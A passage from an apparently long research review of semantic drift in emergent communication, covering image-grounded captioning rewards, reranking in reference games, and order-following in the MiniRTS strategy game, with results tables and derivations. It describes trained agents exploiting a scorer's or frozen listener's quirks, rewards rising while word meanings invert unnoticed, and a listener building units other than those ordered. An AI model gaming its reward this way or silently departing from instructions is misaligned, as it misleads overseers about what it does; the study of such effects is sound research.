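|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 22 | 57 | 38 | 17 | 32 | 26 |
| With fluency | 55 | 72 | 39 | 18 | 21 | 25 |
| With fluency and images | 62 | 74 | 43 | 26 | 33 | 29 |

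The fluency reward greatly improved recall of function words such as "to" and "the", but recall of nouns and verbs barely changed and recall of adjectives fell by 11 points. Adding the image reward restored adjective recall and raised recall of verbs by 8 points and nouns by 4. These content words carry most of a caption's information about its picture, so we would expect this pattern if the image reward ties words to visible things.

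Lee and colleagues took these figures from the TED-talk data, which has no photographs. The benefit therefore extended beyond captions, but the table does not show how well image matching preserved words in captions. The table also counts only exact matches, so a correct synonym counts as a miss.

Without the fluency reward, image matching raised the English BLEU score only from 12.38 to 14.20. Lee and colleagues point out that BLEU depends mostly on surface form, which a matching model hardly constrains. They do not say whether substitutions like "punk" for "child" appeared in this condition, so it is unclear whether images alone would have prevented them.

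The method needs a picture for every training message and a matching model that already links words to pictures as people do. It suits captions better than negotiation, where no photograph shows what "deal" or "tomorrow" means. Lu and colleagues object that grounding is less suitable for general tasks because it depends on extra labelled data. But when their own method, seeded iterated learning, produced fluent captions with the wrong content, they named the lack of grounding as one possible cause.

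### Images as a test

Lu and colleagues repeated the translation game with a different training method, and the drift returned. The German score rose by 11.3 points while the English score fell by 10.2. Limiting the length of the messages reduced the fall to 6.0.

They used image matching as a measurement instead of a reward. A separate pretrained model used each English message to pick the right photograph out of 20. Its accuracy fell as the English drifted, which shows that the messages had lost content as well as grammar. This test measures meaning more closely than BLEU does, because a correct paraphrase can still lead to the right picture. But it doesn't isolate changed words, because a message that leaves out the child will also be harder to match.

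### Images as the main reward

Later studies trained image captioners with CLIP, a much larger matching model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) used the similarity between caption and image as the only reward. A CLIP model then ranked the right image first for 42.5 percent of the captions, compared with 29.5 percent for human captions. But the captions repeated words and ended in fragments such as "motion position area motionn". Adding a grammar score to the reward removed much of this but lowered the retrieval rate to 35.8 percent. The image reward improved content words but did little for grammar, the opposite of the fluency reward's effect in the translation game.

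A captioner can learn to exploit the quirks of the model that scores it, so a high score from CLIP does not prove that people understand its captions. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, therefore tested their captions on people. They trained their captioner with a reference game in which the listener, a frozen CLIP model, had to find the target among 100 images. People then tried to pick the target from ten similar images. They succeeded 36.2 percent of the time with captions from before this training, 47.6 percent with captions from after it, and 42.8 percent with the original human captions, which came from web pages and were often vague.

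Over the same training, the captions' BLEU score against the human captions fell from 7.3 to 3.9. The captioner's wording had become less like the human captions but easier for people to understand, mainly because it used plain visual words such as "red" and "denim". A fall in BLEU on its own is therefore poor evidence that words have changed meaning. Dessì and colleagues also suggest switching between several matching models during training, so that the captioner does not adapt to one model's quirks.

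The frozen listener matters here because images in a game do not fix word meanings if the listener can adapt. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used an image reference game to improve a translation model, training speaker and listener together. They expected drift, so they added a KL penalty towards a language model that does not receive the image. When the speaker worked from a written caption, the game raised the average BLEU score for Nepali from 3.60 to 4.14. When it worked from the image alone, the score for Sinhala fell from 2.95 to 0.04.

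### Checking what a caption claims

More recent rewards test the content of a caption in more detail. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the caption to a separate language model that had no access to the image, then asked that model multiple-choice questions about the image. The captioner's reward was the share of correct answers. If the caption mentions a "red frisbee", the model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. A captioner that used "red" for blue would lose reward whenever an answer depended on the colour, as long as the answering model was not trained with it.

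*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) split each caption into single claims and had a vision-language model check them against the image. It rewarded the share of correct claims, the coverage of a reference caption and the quality of the language. Removing the reward for correct claims lowered a measure of accuracy and completeness from 52.0 to 41.2 but hardly changed the captions' score in head-to-head comparisons of quality (−12.0 to −13.8). Removing the language reward raised the first measure slightly, to 53.4, but lowered the head-to-head score to −51.0 and made the captions nearly twice as long. Neither study tracked individual words, so the results don't show how often meanings changed.

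Image checks are also less reliable for relations between objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes how CLIP often fails to link an attribute to the right object, as if a caption were an unordered collection of words. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) swapped the objects in phrases such as "cat on mat" and found that CLIP kept little information about which object was where. None of the vision-language models the paper tested kept more information about spatial relations than an unordered list of words would.

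If a speaker swapped "red" and "blue" everywhere, such a matching model could still detect the change in pictures that contain only one of the colours. But if the speaker swapped them only in pictures with both, "a child in red beside a dog in blue" would become "a child in blue beside a dog in red". The two sentences contain the same words, so the matching model might score them almost equally, and the image reward would do little to prevent the swap.

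## Choosing among ready-made captions: "tree" for "ground"

Lazaridou and colleagues tried to avoid drift by leaving the captioning model unchanged and using the reward only to choose among its sentences, a method called reranking. The messages stayed fluent, and people understood one reranker better than any other speaker that generated its own sentences. But another reranker sent "the tent is in the tree", where Lazaridou and colleagues take "tree" to refer to the ground.

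### From twenty captions to one message

In the game with the cartoon scenes of Jenny and Mike, the researchers freeze the weights of the pretrained captioning model. Each round then has four steps:

1. The captioning model receives only the target picture and generates 20 sentences about it, drawing words at random according to its probabilities.
2. A small network, the scorer, receives the 20 sentences and both pictures, and gives each sentence a probability of being sent.
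3. The speaker sends one of the sentences, and the listener picks a picture.
4. REINFORCE adjusts only the scorer's weights according to the reward, while the listener learns from the correct answer.

The reranking speaker chooses among 20 whole sentences, whereas a fine-tuned speaker chooses each word from a vocabulary of 2,685. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the larger number of choices made fine-tuning on reward harder. Reranking also gives the speaker more information, because the scorer receives the distractor and the captioning model does not.

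The idea of choosing a caption by its likely effect on a listener is older. In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) built a speaker that used a model of the listener to choose its descriptions. People succeeded 81 percent of the time with its descriptions, compared with 69 percent for existing methods.

### Two ways to score a sentence

Lazaridou and colleagues compared two kinds of scorer. In the formulas below, *s* is a candidate sentence, *t* is the target picture, *d* is the distractor, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the total for all 20 candidates gives the probabilities.

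The product-of-experts reranker multiplies the judgements of two models:

P(*s*) ∝ f(*s* | *t*, *d*) · c(*s* | *t*)^λ

Here f is the scorer's probability for the sentence, given both pictures and which one is the target, and c is the captioning model's probability for the same sentence. The researchers set c's weight, λ, to 0 or 1. When λ is 0, the captioning model still supplies the candidates, but c doesn't affect which one is chosen.

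The noisy-channel reranker replaces f with an estimate of what the listener will do:

P(*s*) ∝ h(pick *t* | *s*, *t*, *d*) · c(*s* | *t*)

The factor h is the probability that a listener would pick the target after receiving the sentence. It comes from the speaker's own model of the listener, which also learns from the task reward.

The scorers f and h both treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, so each gives "the tent is in the tree" the same score as "the tree is in the tent". The product of experts merges the two pictures into one list of numbers before comparing it with the sentence, while the noisy channel compares the sentence with each picture separately.

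In the invented example below, the target shows a tent on the ground, the distractor has no tent, and Jenny wears a hat in both. The example has three candidates instead of 20. For the three sentences, in table order, the scorer's f is 10, 30 and 60 percent, and h is 50, 95 and 90 percent.

| Candidate | Captioning model (c) | Product of experts, λ = 0 | Product of experts, λ = 1 | Noisy channel |
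|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jenny is wearing a hat" | 50% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| "The tent is on the ground" | 35% | 30% | 43% | 46% |
| "The tent is in the tree" | 15% | 60% | 37% | 19% |

Including the captioning model's probability makes the false sentence less likely, but it also makes the sentence about the hat more likely, even though that sentence doesn't help tell the pictures apart. A speaker can therefore describe the picture more accurately while being less helpful to the person who has to find it.

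### Fluent candidates and a reward for usefulness

The speaker's messages are almost certain to be fluent because every candidate comes from a fixed model trained on human captions. The method also limits how far the speaker can move from that model. The speaker can send a sentence only if it is among the 20 candidates, and the chance of that is at most 20 times the chance that the captioning model writes it in a single draw. For any picture, the KL divergence of the speaker's messages from the captioning model is therefore at most ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, whatever the scorer learns.

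Choosing among ready-made captions rules out some changes of meaning. In the child–dog game, the captioning model wrote the "dog" sentence for 2 percent of children. That sentence would be among 20 candidates in only 33 percent of rounds, so a reranker could not complete the swap. But if the captioning model called 30 percent of children dogs, the wrong sentence would be among the candidates in 99.9 percent of rounds. The words most at risk are therefore those that the captioning model already misuses.

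The reward depends only on the listener's choice, so the scorer learns which sentences lead its own listener to the right picture, whether or not they are true. A false sentence can work as well as a true one if one of its words identifies the target, or if the listener has learned to choose the target in response to it.

A formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper about flattery in language models trained on human feedback, describes how selection can turn an occasional error into a habit. It applies to a system that generates N candidates and always keeps the one with the highest score:

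change in how often a trait occurs = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 for a sentence with the trait and 0 for one without it, and U is the share of the model's sentences that score no higher than that sentence. The covariance is positive if the trait is more common among sentences with very high scores. Suppose 10 percent of captions contain a certain error, and the scorer ranks those captions above all others. With 20 candidates, the error then appears in 88 percent of the messages. If the error is unrelated to the score, the same captioning model produces messages with the error only 10 percent of the time.

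### "The tent is in the tree"

The sentence came from the product-of-experts reranker with λ set to 0, so the captioning model's probability did not affect the choice. Lazaridou and colleagues say that this kind of speaker occasionally shifted the meanings of words. Their example is "tree" for "ground", but they do not report how often such shifts happened.

This is semantic drift only if the speaker used "tree" for the ground more often after training on reward and the listener acted on that use. The captioning model was frozen, so it cannot have learned the new use from the reward. But the scorer could have learned to choose "tree" sentences for scenes with something on the ground, and the listener could have learned to respond to them.

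A simpler explanation is that the captioning model made a mistake and the scorer chose the mistaken caption because it helped identify the target. If the distractor had no tent, the word "tent" was enough to identify the target. The captioning model did make mistakes about this picture. When it chose the most likely word at each step, it produced "mike is wearing a hat", and Lazaridou and colleagues mark "mike" as wrong. The scorer also ignores word order, so if the target contained both a tree and a tent, both words fit the picture even though the sentence was false. In that case "tree" would still have meant a tree.

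Other experiments show that inaccurate captions can help a machine listener without any joint training. Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022), in *Communication breakdown*, gave captions from an ordinary captioning model to a separately trained image-matching model, which had to find the right frame among ten from the same video scene. The matching model succeeded 27.9 percent of the time with these captions and 17.4 percent with human ones, although many of the machine captions were vague or wrong. On a subset of scenes where the matching model was right exactly half the time, people given the same machine captions found the right frame in 12.8 percent of cases, barely above the 10 percent expected by chance.

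The two models in that experiment used the same kind of image encoder, CLIP, so they may have made similar mistakes about the same frames. The speaker and listener in Lazaridou and colleagues' work also start from the same pretrained image network. So a caption that seems wrong to a person could still be informative to the listener from the first round.

A false description can also fit the target better than it fits the distractor. In *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games* (2017), machine listeners accepted "concrete" as a description of yellowish grass when the other picture showed green grass, while people tended to find it unclear. This doesn't require a new meaning for "concrete", since yellowish grass may simply look more like concrete than green grass does. Choosing descriptions by a machine listener's score still raised people's average accuracy on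 a speaker's top five descriptions from 64.2 to 82.6 percent.

One sentence is not enough to tell which explanation is right for "tree". A researcher would need to compare how often the captioning model's candidates use "tree" for the ground with how often the scorer's chosen sentences do. Pictures without trees would be the most informative. If the chosen sentences use "tree" this way more often than the candidates, and the speaker's own listener responds to the word differently from a held-out listener, the word has drifted. If the chosen sentences use it more often but both listeners respond alike, the scorer may only be selecting a convenient error. That selection can also lead to drift, because a listener that keeps receiving the same useful error can learn to rely on it.

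### People as listeners

To test whether the messages still worked as English, Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements for each speaker. They grouped similar speakers and mixed their messages within a session so that the players could not learn any one speaker's habits. They also tested the messages on a fixed listener that had not trained with any of these speakers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the difficult pairs, in which the two pictures are similar.

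| Speaker | Own listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no task reward | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Fine-tuned on reward, with KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 |
| Trained on captions and reward together | 94 | 71 | 71 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92 | 81 | 81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91 | 83 | 78 |
| Noisy channel | 83 | 84 | 86 |

The captioning model's row shows the version that picks the most likely word at each step. For the speaker trained on captions and reward together, the captioning objective had a weight of 0.1. Raising this weight to 1 lowered the success rate of the speaker's own listener to 90 percent and that of people to 69 percent.

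A speaker's success with its own listener was a poor guide to its success with people. In the extreme case, a pair that learned only from reward, without human captions, succeeded 98 percent of the time, while people did no better than chance with the same speaker. Of the speakers in the table, the one that did best with its own listener was among the worst with people.

The product-of-experts reranker lost 11 points when people replaced its own listener, and the same 11 points when the fixed listener did. This suggests that the cause was co-adaptation and not a general difference between people and machines. Adding the captioning model's probability did not close the gap. People's success went from 81 to 78 percent, which could be chance with 400 judgements behind each figure. If the drop is real, one possible reason is that likelier captions are often less specific.

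The noisy channel shows no such gap, since people did slightly better than its own listener. It is also the only reranker of generated captions that Lazaridou and colleagues found significantly better for people than the captioning model (p < 0.005). Comparing the sentence with each picture separately may have helped. The product of experts can learn to use a certain word for a certain combination of pictures, while the noisy channel has to link the word to something in one picture. Lazaridou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the noisy channel could still in principle link "tree" to bare ground.

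Whether a person picks the right picture tests how useful a caption is, not whether its words have kept their meanings. A true but vague caption fails this test, and a false one can pass it. If only the target had a tent, a person who read "the tent is in the tree" would probably choose correctly. In a 2023 captioning experiment by Dessì and colleagues, the captioner wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird, but the caption also mentioned a pink nose, and the person found the right picture.

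### Why rerankers score well on text measures

Lazaridou and colleagues also calculated the average fluency score and conditional score of the messages. Values closer to zero mean likelier messages.

| Speaker | Fluency score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no task reward | −8.63 | −7.72 |
| Fine-tuned on reward, with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 |
| Trained on captions and reward together | −18.08 | −19.67 |
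| Product of experts, λ = 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | −8.95 | −7.94 |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 |

The rerankers do well on the conditional score "by construction", as Lazaridou and colleagues point out. The score and all the rerankers' candidates come from a model that receives the picture, and two of the three rerankers also use that model's probability to choose. A good score is therefore partly a result of how the speaker works and gives little independent evidence that the words kept their meanings. If the captioning model often confuses trees with the ground, its score for "the tent is in the tree" may be quite high.

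The conditional score also does not rank the rerankers by how well people understood them. The product of experts with λ at 1 has the best conditional score of the three but the lowest human success. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that the conditional score did not significantly predict human success within any speaker's messages.

Together, the results favour reranking over fine-tuning. People found messages from the fine-tuned speaker with the KL penalty harder to understand than those from the captioning model it started from, while the rerankers' messages were about as easy or easier. Part of this advantage comes from the scorer's access to the distractor, which the fine-tuned speaker never receives. The captioning model doesn't receive it either, so this does not explain why fine-tuning made messages worse than plain captions. Reranking still left the 11-point gap for the product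 of experts and a few messages like the one about the tent.

Lazaridou and colleagues then used human-written captions as the candidates, so every message was fluent and true of the target. When the scorer and both agents' image networks learned from the game, the product-of-experts pair succeeded 96 percent of the time and people 88 percent. With the image networks frozen, the pair succeeded 88 percent of the time and people 92 percent. True captions alone therefore did not prevent the agents from developing a private understanding when their image networks could also learn.

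### Training against a listener that does not change

The speaker's own listener can adapt to false or vague messages, so an obvious remedy is to stop the listener from learning. Lazaridou and colleagues first trained a listener on human captions, choosing for each target the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. They then froze this listener and used it to reward new speakers. The figures are again percentages on difficult pairs.

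| Speaker | People, after training with its own listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on reward, with KL penalty | 69 | 75 | 81 |
| Trained on captions and reward together | 71 | 68 | 80 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81 | 86 | 93 |
| Noisy channel | 86 | 87 | 88 |

The fixed listener helped the product-of-experts reranker, which reached 86 percent with people, and helped the fine-tuned speaker by a similar amount. It made almost no difference to the noisy channel, which had little gap to close. The speaker trained on captions and reward together got slightly worse with people.

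A fixed listener cannot develop a new code with the speaker, but the speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's mistakes. If the listener already treats "tree" as a good description of some patch of ground, the speaker is rewarded for saying "tree", and nothing in the game corrects either of them. The product-of-experts reranker succeeded 93 percent of the time with the listener that rewarded it, 7 points more than with people.

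Researchers have since tried the same remedy with much larger models. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a vision-language model to describe an object in a photograph so that a frozen copy of the original model could point to it. People who read the model's descriptions clicked on the right object 75.2 percent of the time before training and 86.0 percent after, compared with 92.5 percent for human-written descriptions. The model's descriptions grew from an average of 15.4 words to 18.1, while human-written ones averaged 3.4.

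Another of their speakers earned a reward for each word that brought the listener's guess closer to the object, and its descriptions averaged 4.4 words. When a held-out machine listener judged the messages, this speaker ranked second among the eight trained speakers on a combined measure of success and brevity. But people succeeded only 73.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than before the speaker was trained, and Wright and Suhr conclude that some of its behaviour was harder for people to understand. Testing with a held-out machine listener can therefore miss problems that people have with the messages.

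Messages can become shorter without becoming private. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a listener on human captions, then tuned only the speaker to favour the shortest description that led the listener to the right image. In games where the same photographs came up repeatedly, the speaker's messages to people became 41 percent shorter while success rose by about 15 percent. The people saw the correct answer after every round, so they could connect each shortened phrase to the fuller description that came before it, but someone who read only the last messages would lack that history.

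The choice of distractors also matters, because a listener needs only enough information to rule them out. In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe line charts so that a frozen language model could pick the right series of numbers from four. With randomly chosen distractors, the captioner earned almost the full reward, since stating the line's approximate level was usually enough. With distractors that had a similar average and range, it earned less reward but wrote better captions. Two language models not used in training identified the right series from these captions 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.4 percent when the captioner had trained with random distractors. Zhang and colleagues warn that a correct identification does not guarantee that every statement in the caption is true.

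## Orders in a strategy game: "swordman" for "spearman"

In the picture game, a false caption could be the captioning model's mistake. Jacob and colleagues avoided this problem by studying orders instead of descriptions. Their speaker directs an army in a strategy game and can send only orders from a list of 500 that human players often used. Training cannot change the wording of these orders, so structural drift is impossible and any drift must be in what the orders mean. Jacob and colleagues also counted which units the listener built after each kind of order, so their evidence does not depend on a single odd sentence.

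They began with the two-button game, where they could work out exactly when joint training leads to drift and how a second task might prevent it.

### How reward moves the two agents

As before, red is the right button for a triangle and blue for a square. The two shapes are equally common, and the pair earns 1 for the right button and 0 for the wrong one. Let *p* be the probability that the speaker sends the English message, and *q* the probability that the listener pushes the button the message names. The listener pushes the right button if both agents follow English or if neither does, so the expected reward is

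*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

This reward changes at a rate of 2*q* − 1 as *p* increases, and at a rate of 2*p* − 1 as *q* increases. Training adjusts each probability in proportion to its rate. The speaker therefore moves towards English if the listener follows English more than half the time, and away from it if the listener does so less than half the time. The listener responds to the speaker in the same way.

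If one agent starts above one half and the other below, they move in opposite directions at first. To find where they end up, let *x* = *p* − ½ and *y* = *q* − ½, so that positive values mean a leaning towards English. With very small training steps, and without a factor of 2 that affects only the speed, the two agents change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *y*  and  d*y*/d*t* = *x*

Adding these equations gives the rate of change of *x* + *y*, which equals *x* + *y* itself. Subtracting them shows that *x* − *y* changes at a rate of −(*x* − *y*). With a subscript 0 for starting values, the solution is

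*x* + *y* = (*x*₀ + *y*₀) · e^*t*

*x* − *y* = (*x*₀ − *y*₀) · e^(−*t*)

The difference between the agents therefore shrinks, while their combined leaning grows exponentially in whichever direction it started. If *x*₀ + *y*₀ is negative, which happens exactly when the starting values of *p* and *q* add up to less than 1, both agents end at probability 0, the reversed code. This is the condition for drift stated earlier. If the starting values add up to more than 1, both agents end at probability 1 and speak English. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but Jacob and colleagues prove that this limit does not change the outcome, because once one agent reaches 0 or 1, the other follows.

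### A listener that starts at 70 percent

Suppose the listener follows English 70 percent of the time but the speaker sends the English message only 20 percent of the time. The two probabilities add up to 0.9, so the pair will drift. The table shows how both probabilities change during training, in arbitrary units of time.

| Time | Speaker sends the English message | Listener pushes the named button | Expected reward |
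|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 59% | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 0.59 |
| 2.0 | 10% | 16% | 0.77 |
| 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The speaker's English improves at first, because the listener still mostly follows English. But the listener changes faster, because the speaker's probability of using English is further from one half than the listener's probability of following it. By time 0.8, the listener pushes red only half the time when told "push red". After that, both agents move towards the reversed code, and "push red" comes to mean pushing blue.

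The expected reward rises throughout, from 0.38 to 1. It doesn't dip when the listener's reading of "push red" passes one half and inverts, so a researcher who followed only the reward would see steady progress.

If the speaker had started slightly better, at 35 percent, the probabilities would have added up to 1.05. The listener would have fallen to about 63 percent and then recovered, and both agents would have ended up using English instead.

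### A second task with the opposite reward

Jacob and colleagues' remedy is to train the listener on more than one task. The simplest version adds a second task with the opposite reward, in which the listener should push blue for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own speaker, but the two speakers share one listener, whose response depends only on the message.

The proof assumes that both speakers start with the same habits. Suppose each sends "push red" for a triangle 20 percent of the time and "push blue" 80 percent. These messages are mostly wrong in the original task but mostly right in the opposite task, where blue is the correct button for a triangle. The original task therefore lowers the listener's probability of following English as fast as the opposite task raises it, so the probability stays at 70 percent at first.

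Meanwhile, both speakers are learning to communicate with a listener that usually follows English, so both move towards English messages for their own tasks. The listener then gets more reward by following English more often, and its probability of doing so starts to rise too.

In symbols, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the speakers for the original and opposite tasks send "push red" for a triangle. With *y* again measuring the listener's leaning towards English, the agents change as follows:

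d*p*₁/d*t* = *y*/2,  d*p*₂/d*t* = −*y*/2,  d*y*/d*t* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ start out equal, the solution for the listener is

*y* = *y*₀ · cosh(*t*/√2)

The function cosh starts at 1 and only increases. A listener that starts above one half therefore moves steadily towards English, and the speakers' starting point no longer appears in the formula.

If the listener and both speakers reversed "red" and "blue", they would earn full reward in both tasks, so the second task does not make English more rewarding than the reversed code. It only changes which starting points lead to which code.

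The assumption about the speakers' starting habits also matters. It fits speakers that favour a certain message for a certain shape whatever the task, but not speakers that have confused "red" and "blue", since they would be wrong in both tasks. If each speaker sent the English message for its own task only 20 percent of the time, the same equations would take a 70 percent listener to the reversed code despite the second task. Adding another speaker with the original task and the same 20 percent start would not help either, because both speakers would move the listener in the same direction.

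Each agent in the proof is a single number that applies to both messages, so a listener that follows "push red" 70 percent of the time must also follow "push blue" 70 percent of the time. It cannot learn to always push red and ignore the message. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes different messages should lead to different actions, and they leave more general games to future work.

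### Human orders in a strategy game

They tested the remedy on neural networks in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's base. Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) developed this version of the game in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*. Its seven kinds of unit are peasants, swordmen, spearmen, cavalry, archers, dragons and catapults. Swordmen are effective against spearmen, spearmen against cavalry, and cavalry against swordmen. Each side sees only part of the map, so a player has to find out what the enemy is building before choosing units to counter it.

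Hu and colleagues collected 5,392 games in which two people played as a team against a program with a fixed strategy. One person wrote orders in ordinary English but could not control any units. The other controlled the units and had to carry out the current order, even if it seemed a poor way to win. New players had to pass a test in which a script checked whether they followed orders, such as building a barrack when told to. The games produced 76,045 orders paired with the actions that followed. These pairs establish what people mean by "build a swordman", so researchers can measure drift from that meaning.

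The speaker network learned to choose orders the way people did. It converts the state of the game and each of the 500 most frequent orders into lists of numbers, then computes how well each order fits the state. Typical orders are "Send all peasants to mine" and "Build a workshop". People wrote all the orders, including terse ones such as "Idle peasant mine", and other people followed them. The listener network learned to imitate the players who controlled the units. For each unit, it picks a type of action, such as attacking or training a new unit, and then a target.

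The orders helped the agents. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a pair with 500 orders won 57.9 percent of its games against a model that imitated human actions without any orders, and lost 30.5 percent. A pair with 50 orders won 47.8 percent.

None of the 100 most frequent orders mentions swordmen or spearmen. The last order on that list occurred 41 times, so no single order for either unit occurred more than 41 times, while "Build a dragon" occurred 168 times. People may still have mentioned swordmen and spearmen often in less standard wording, so these counts do not prove that the listener learned the two words badly.

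### Training to win

Jacob and colleagues started with a speaker and listener that had learned only from the human games, then trained both in games against five programs. Each program built one kind of unit and attacked as soon as it was ready. The pair received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. No part of this reward depended on whether the listener carried out its orders.

For multitask training, the researchers created several versions of the game, labelled B to J, by changing how effective each kind of unit was against the others. The versions had different best strategies. Each had its own speaker, which started from the same pretrained speaker, and all the speakers shared a single listener. The multitask agents for the original game also trained on versions B and C, and another group trained on G, H and J.

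The table gives the percentage of games won against the five programs. Standard training used 15,000 games for each version of the game, and the longer training used three times as many.

| Version | Before reward training | Single-task | Multitask | Single-task, longer | Multitask, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| G | 11.6 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
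| H | 26.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 91.4 | 83.5 |
| J | 14.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Both kinds of training greatly improved on imitation. In the original game, the win rate rose from 30.3 percent to 65.7 percent with single-task training and to 76.5 percent with multitask training. Multitask training was also better in versions G and J, but not in H.

The multitask listener trained on three versions at once, so it played three times as many games in total as the single-task listener. When the single-task pair also played 45,000 games, all in the original version, it won 86.9 percent. Multitask training helped when the number of games in each version was fixed, but it was not the quickest way to get good at one version. It is relevant here mainly because of its effect on the meanings of the orders.

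### Units ordered and units built

To measure those meanings, Jacob and colleagues sampled orders from a randomly chosen speaker and gave them to the single-task and multitask listeners. They kept the cases where the order contained "create", "build", "train" or "make" and a unit's name, and where the listener trained a unit of any kind. For each unit name, they calculated how often the listener trained each kind of unit.

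The off-diagonal entries, where the listener built a different unit from the one named, add up to 2.98 for the single-task listener and 1.98 for the multitask listener.

The percentages of units built add up to 100 for each unit named, so these sums are easier to interpret as averages. If the table includes all seven kinds of unit, the single-task listener built something other than the named unit in about 43 percent of cases, and the multitask listener in about 28 percent. These averages give every unit word the same weight, however often the speaker used it. Multitask training reduced the mismatch by only about a third.

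Some of the mismatch may not be drift. A listener trained only by imitation also makes mistakes, and Jacob and colleagues did not report the same table for the listener before reward training. Hu and colleagues found that their listener sometimes acted without orders, partly because people had done so too. The listener also uses the last five orders, since an order like "build 3 peasants" may take a while to complete. A peasant that appears after an order for a dragon may therefore be a response to an earlier order, or to none. The comparison between the two listeners is stronger evidence than either total, because both started from the same pretrained model and had the same test.

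### Why "swordman" moved most

Some unit words changed meaning more than others, and Jacob and colleagues single out "swordman". They suggest that spearmen were slightly stronger than swordmen overall, so a listener that happened to build spearmen when told to build swordmen won a little more often. Training on wins would then strengthen this misreading.

Suppose the pair wins 60 percent of games when the listener builds swordmen as ordered and 62 percent when it builds spearmen instead. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw, the average reward is 0.20 for obeying and 0.24 for misreading. The difference is small but consistent, so over thousands of games the listener's weights shift towards building spearmen after the word "swordman".

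In the two-button game, the reversed code earns the same reward as English and works only if both agents change. Here the listener's misreading raises the reward even if the speaker stays the same. The speaker could also have learned to order spearmen more often, which would have produced more of them without any drift. Both changes lead to a similar army and a similar reward, and the two agents train at the same time, so the reward doesn't favour the change that keeps the word's meaning.

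This explanation is a hypothesis that Jacob and colleagues did not test separately. They also do not say what made spearmen stronger. The attack multipliers, which set how much damage each kind of unit does to each other kind, do not seem to be the reason. The table gives these multipliers for the original game and for the two versions that the multitask listener also played.

| Attacker | Against swordmen | Against spearmen | Against cavalry | Against archers | Against dragons |
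|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swordman, original | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Spearman, original | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Swordman, version B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Spearman, version B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Swordman, version C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Spearman, version C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the original game, each unit's multipliers add up to 4, and swordmen beat spearmen when the two meet. Any overall advantage for spearmen must come from something else, such as their cost or the building that produces them.

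Multitask training might protect the word because the attack multipliers differ between versions of the game. In version B, swordmen can attack dragons and spearmen cannot, so a listener that built spearmen instead of swordmen would be helpless against a program that sends dragons. In version C, the two units swap attack multipliers, which changes the best choice against a given enemy. The shared listener has one set of weights for all versions, so a habit of building spearmen after "swordman" might help in the original game but hurt in another. Jacob and colleagues did not test which versions made the difference.

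The off-diagonal entries could also come from the listener overriding orders that suit the situation badly, since it receives the state of the game along with the order. Spearmen are three times as effective as swordmen against cavalry. If the listener built spearmen after an order for swordmen mainly when the enemy had cavalry, it would be overriding the order, and "swordman" might still mean swordmen when the choice mattered less. If it did so whatever the enemy had, a change of meaning would be the better explanation. The published table combines all situations, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a person who read the order would expect the wrong unit.

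### Giving the listener another speaker

In the second test, a partner swap, Jacob and colleagues paired each listener with a new speaker that had learned only from the human games. A listener that has adapted to its own speaker's private meanings should do worse with a speaker that uses the orders as people do. The single-task listener won 48.4 percent of its games in the original version and the multitask listener won 60.7 percent.

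They also used speakers that had learned from reward in versions D, E and F, where neither listener had trained. The table gives the win rates for all four speakers.

| Speaker | Single-task | Multitask | Single-task, longer | Multitask, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only, original game | 48.4 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 67.2 |
| Trained in version D | 74.8 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| Trained in version E | 57.5 | 72.9 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
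| Trained in version F | 73.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 92.3 |

The multitask listener did better with every new speaker. Its success also depended on the orders it received. In version D, it won 88.3 percent of games with the speaker trained for that version but only 33.2 percent with a random speaker.

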